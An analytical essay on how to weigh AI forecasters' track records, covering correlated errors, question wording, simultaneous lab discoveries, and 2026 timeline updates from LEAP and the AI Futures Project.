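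Suppose a forecaster has no bias and the errors follow a bell curve. If the 40 errors were independent, at least 30 would be in the same direction only about once in 450 times. If the correlation between them were 0.3, this would happen more than a third of the time. The experts who see no problem may be thinking of this, since a calibrated forecaster can still miss nearly every question in a year when AI speeds up.

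Good forecasting records are hard to interpret because guessing can also produce them. If a record provides only as much evidence as three independent yes-or-no questions, a guesser has a one-in-eight chance of getting everything right. A survey of 421 guessers would produce about 50 perfect records. Those people might hold different theories about AI and share only a view about the speed of progress that happened to be right.

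Comparing two forecasters question by question doesn't solve this, because if one of them is more optimistic on every question, a year of fast progress puts that person ahead on almost all of them.

Some long-range views may be better than others, but a few years of short-range questions can't yet show which. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

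### Trends and single breakthroughs

Some questions about AI are probably much more predictable than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which averages out the quirks of each. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its brief of November 11 reported a new record of 174, up from 169. That increase equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, so a forecaster who had extended the trend would not have been far wrong about when AI would reach that level. The larger risk is a change in slope, like the one in 2024 that Todd was slow to believe.

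The date of a single breakthrough is much less predictable. Suppose a discovery has the same small chance of happening every month and takes two years on average. The standard deviation of its date is then also about two years, so even someone who knew the monthly chance exactly would typically be wrong by a year or more.

Breakthroughs also depend on decisions that outsiders can't see. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the fluid problem, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. An OpenAI employee who knew about the project might reasonably have given a breakthrough much more than a 5% chance. The public had less information, so its best achievable forecast was worse.

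A 5% event happens one time in 20, so a single miss is weak evidence of a mistake. If the solutions had been independent, a 5% chance of at least one would imply about a 1-in-800 chance of two or more. But once models could solve one such problem, they were likely to solve others, so the second solution adds less evidence than that figure suggests. The stronger evidence of a mistake is how far off other forecasts were. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. He himself gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

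The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the event itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his answer to a LEAP question about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which its rules allow no sooner than two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

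OpenAI published its solution in September 2026, so the institute can't accept it before September 2028, and the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no". Mayland would then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the breakthrough but overlooked the rule and said 90% would score 0.81. The institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026. A similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve "no" as well.

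Forecasts on other versions of the question were very different. In late 2025, 230 people forecasting on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) together gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

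### When two laboratories get the same result

Nobody can rerun the past year of AI research, but two laboratories sometimes work on the same problem at the same time, which is a rough substitute for a rerun. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI released its work on October 26, according to The New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic writes in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal model had found the core of Anthropic's method on October 16.

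If two laboratories each succeeded by luck, independently and after an average wait of a year, they would succeed within a month of each other only about 8% of the time. A close finish therefore suggests that the result depended mostly on how capable the models had become. If so, someone tracking the models' general ability could have predicted the date fairly well.

The evidence is weak, however, because the laboratories are not independent. They train on much of the same text, use similar methods and hardware, and watch each other's announcements. A rumor that one laboratory is close to a result can lead another to work on the same problem or publish sooner, which makes the date look more predictable than it was. People also notice discoveries made at nearly the same time more than discoveries that only one laboratory made.

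The two publication dates for results on the fluid problem can't be counted as independent, because one publication prompted the other. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. When OpenAI's results came out, the two hastily published their own, along with a complaint by Buckmaster about what had happened.

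A better repeat would use discoveries made before either side knew of the other's work. The laboratories could record when they started trying to find each result and when a model first found it. Even then, shared training data would remain a common cause.

### Whether AI forecasters do better on AI

AI forecasters now roughly match professionals on general questions, but there is no sign that they are better at forecasting AI. Alexander attributes the 5% forecast to both groups. No contest seems to have published separate scores for people and AI systems on AI questions, so we don't know which group is more accurate on them.

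There is reason to expect AI forecasters to make the same mistake of underestimating progress. They learn from what people have written, and many can see market prices. Even with web searches, a forecaster whose training stopped several months ago will tend to expect too little progress in a field that improves every month. In the Freeciv replays, AI models also set the upper ends of their ranges too low.

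Forecasting techniques that work elsewhere may also fail for AI. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, notes that forecasting "no change" earns a good record until a large change comes. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, it will take 50 years to happen on average, and until then people who say 0% will outscore those who say 2%. He also suspects that forecasters often haven't considered the correct hypothesis about AI, in which case careful updating on evidence won't lead them to it.

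Forecasters may even have underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's median dates for AI beating the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. The best AI systems had roughly drawn level by July 2026, five months after the survey was published. They have not clearly pulled ahead, so the panel could still be right. Some superforecasters had also argued that an early AI win would reflect the benchmark's design.

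A fair test would give people and AI systems the same questions about AI on the same day, without showing either group market prices. It should include questions on which the overall speed of progress matters little, such as which of two benchmarks will rise more. Without such questions, the test would mainly reward whichever group happened to be more optimistic that year.

### How much weight the new timelines deserve

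Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

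The date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40%. The question is also about what a panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as what will exist. An update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that readers had already criticized the institute for blurring that distinction in its first LEAP report, and that the institute corrected it.

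Experts in the same survey also forecast the longest software task, in hours of human work, that a model would complete 80% of the time. METR, an organization that measures what AI can do, estimates this. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

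The panel's median forecast for when AI would reach eight hours was also late, at 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's measure doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, AI would go from 3.1 to eight hours in about six months, or around the end of 2026. The survey is good evidence of what experts believed in spring 2026, but its record suggests that its dates are too late. It is unclear how much too late, because we don't know how many years of error on AGI correspond to an error of months on a benchmark.

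The AI Futures Project has moved the other way. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecasters' dates had hardly changed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

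The main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of a multiple that high by November below 4%.

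The group then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
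| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 multiple | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rest on METR's estimate or on AI companies' reports about themselves. METR's range also implies a multiple of about 1.2 to 2.5 if AI's share of the acceleration stays the same. The low end would be a much smaller surprise, since the group used 1.2 as a possible value for May. One of the new estimates is based on the model that gave the current pace less than a 4% chance. The group looked for the fault in that model and reached no strong conclusion.

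The group's past errors weaken its forecast less. Progress came at 75% of the pace its earlier scenario predicted, which means events took about a third longer than forecast. If a forecast made in November 2026 for the end of 2027 were wrong by the same proportion, the date would move only to about spring 2028. The group also publishes its reasons, grades its own predictions and has revised its dates in both directions, which makes its forecasts unusually easy to check.

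The AI Futures Project therefore deserves substantial weight on how fast AI's abilities will grow in the next year or so, but less on a precise date. Weighting the group equally with someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of surpassing top experts before 2028 gives a probability of roughly 18% to 33%. That is too high for anyone who expects a deliberate slowdown, because the group's forecast assumes there won't be one. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI's technical progress have done worse on politics and economics, which increasingly determine what happens. A good record on benchmarks therefore helps little in judging whether governments will intervene.

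### What record would earn more weight

Adding more forecasts for the same year provides little more evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the questions have a correlation of 0.3, any number of them is worth at most about 3.3 independent questions. Even if every question were as informative as those with true probabilities spread from 0% to 100%, a perfect forecaster would need about 44 independent questions to show that they do better than always answering 50%. At about 3.3 a year, that would take about 14 years.

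Forecasters can get more evidence of skill from each year by choosing questions that don't all depend on the overall speed of AI progress. Some questions could cover the broad trend, such as the level of the Epoch index. Others could cover which skills will improve fastest, whether companies' revenue will grow faster than benchmark scores, and which laws will pass. A lucky guess about overall speed would not explain doing well on all of these.

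*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including video, logistics and mathematics. For each, it names a task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The author graded all ten in August. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. If AI did all ten, the forecasts were probably too cautious, although progress in the five areas has shared causes, so one fast year could also produce that result. Repeating the exercise every year would help to distinguish the two explanations.

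The AI Futures Project could make its forecast easier to test by publishing the acceleration it expects in each quarter of 2027. If AI is about to replace human researchers, METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up research should soon rise well above 1.7. If several consecutive estimates, made with the same method at more than one company, stay near 1.7 through the middle of 2027, the case for replacement that year would be much weaker.

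The Forecasting Research Institute could ask the LEAP panel for the same quarterly figures. The two groups would then have recorded conflicting forecasts of a quantity that METR could measure within months. The institute should also score both against a rule that extends the current trend, since individual forecasters failed to beat that rule in the institute's 2022 tournament.
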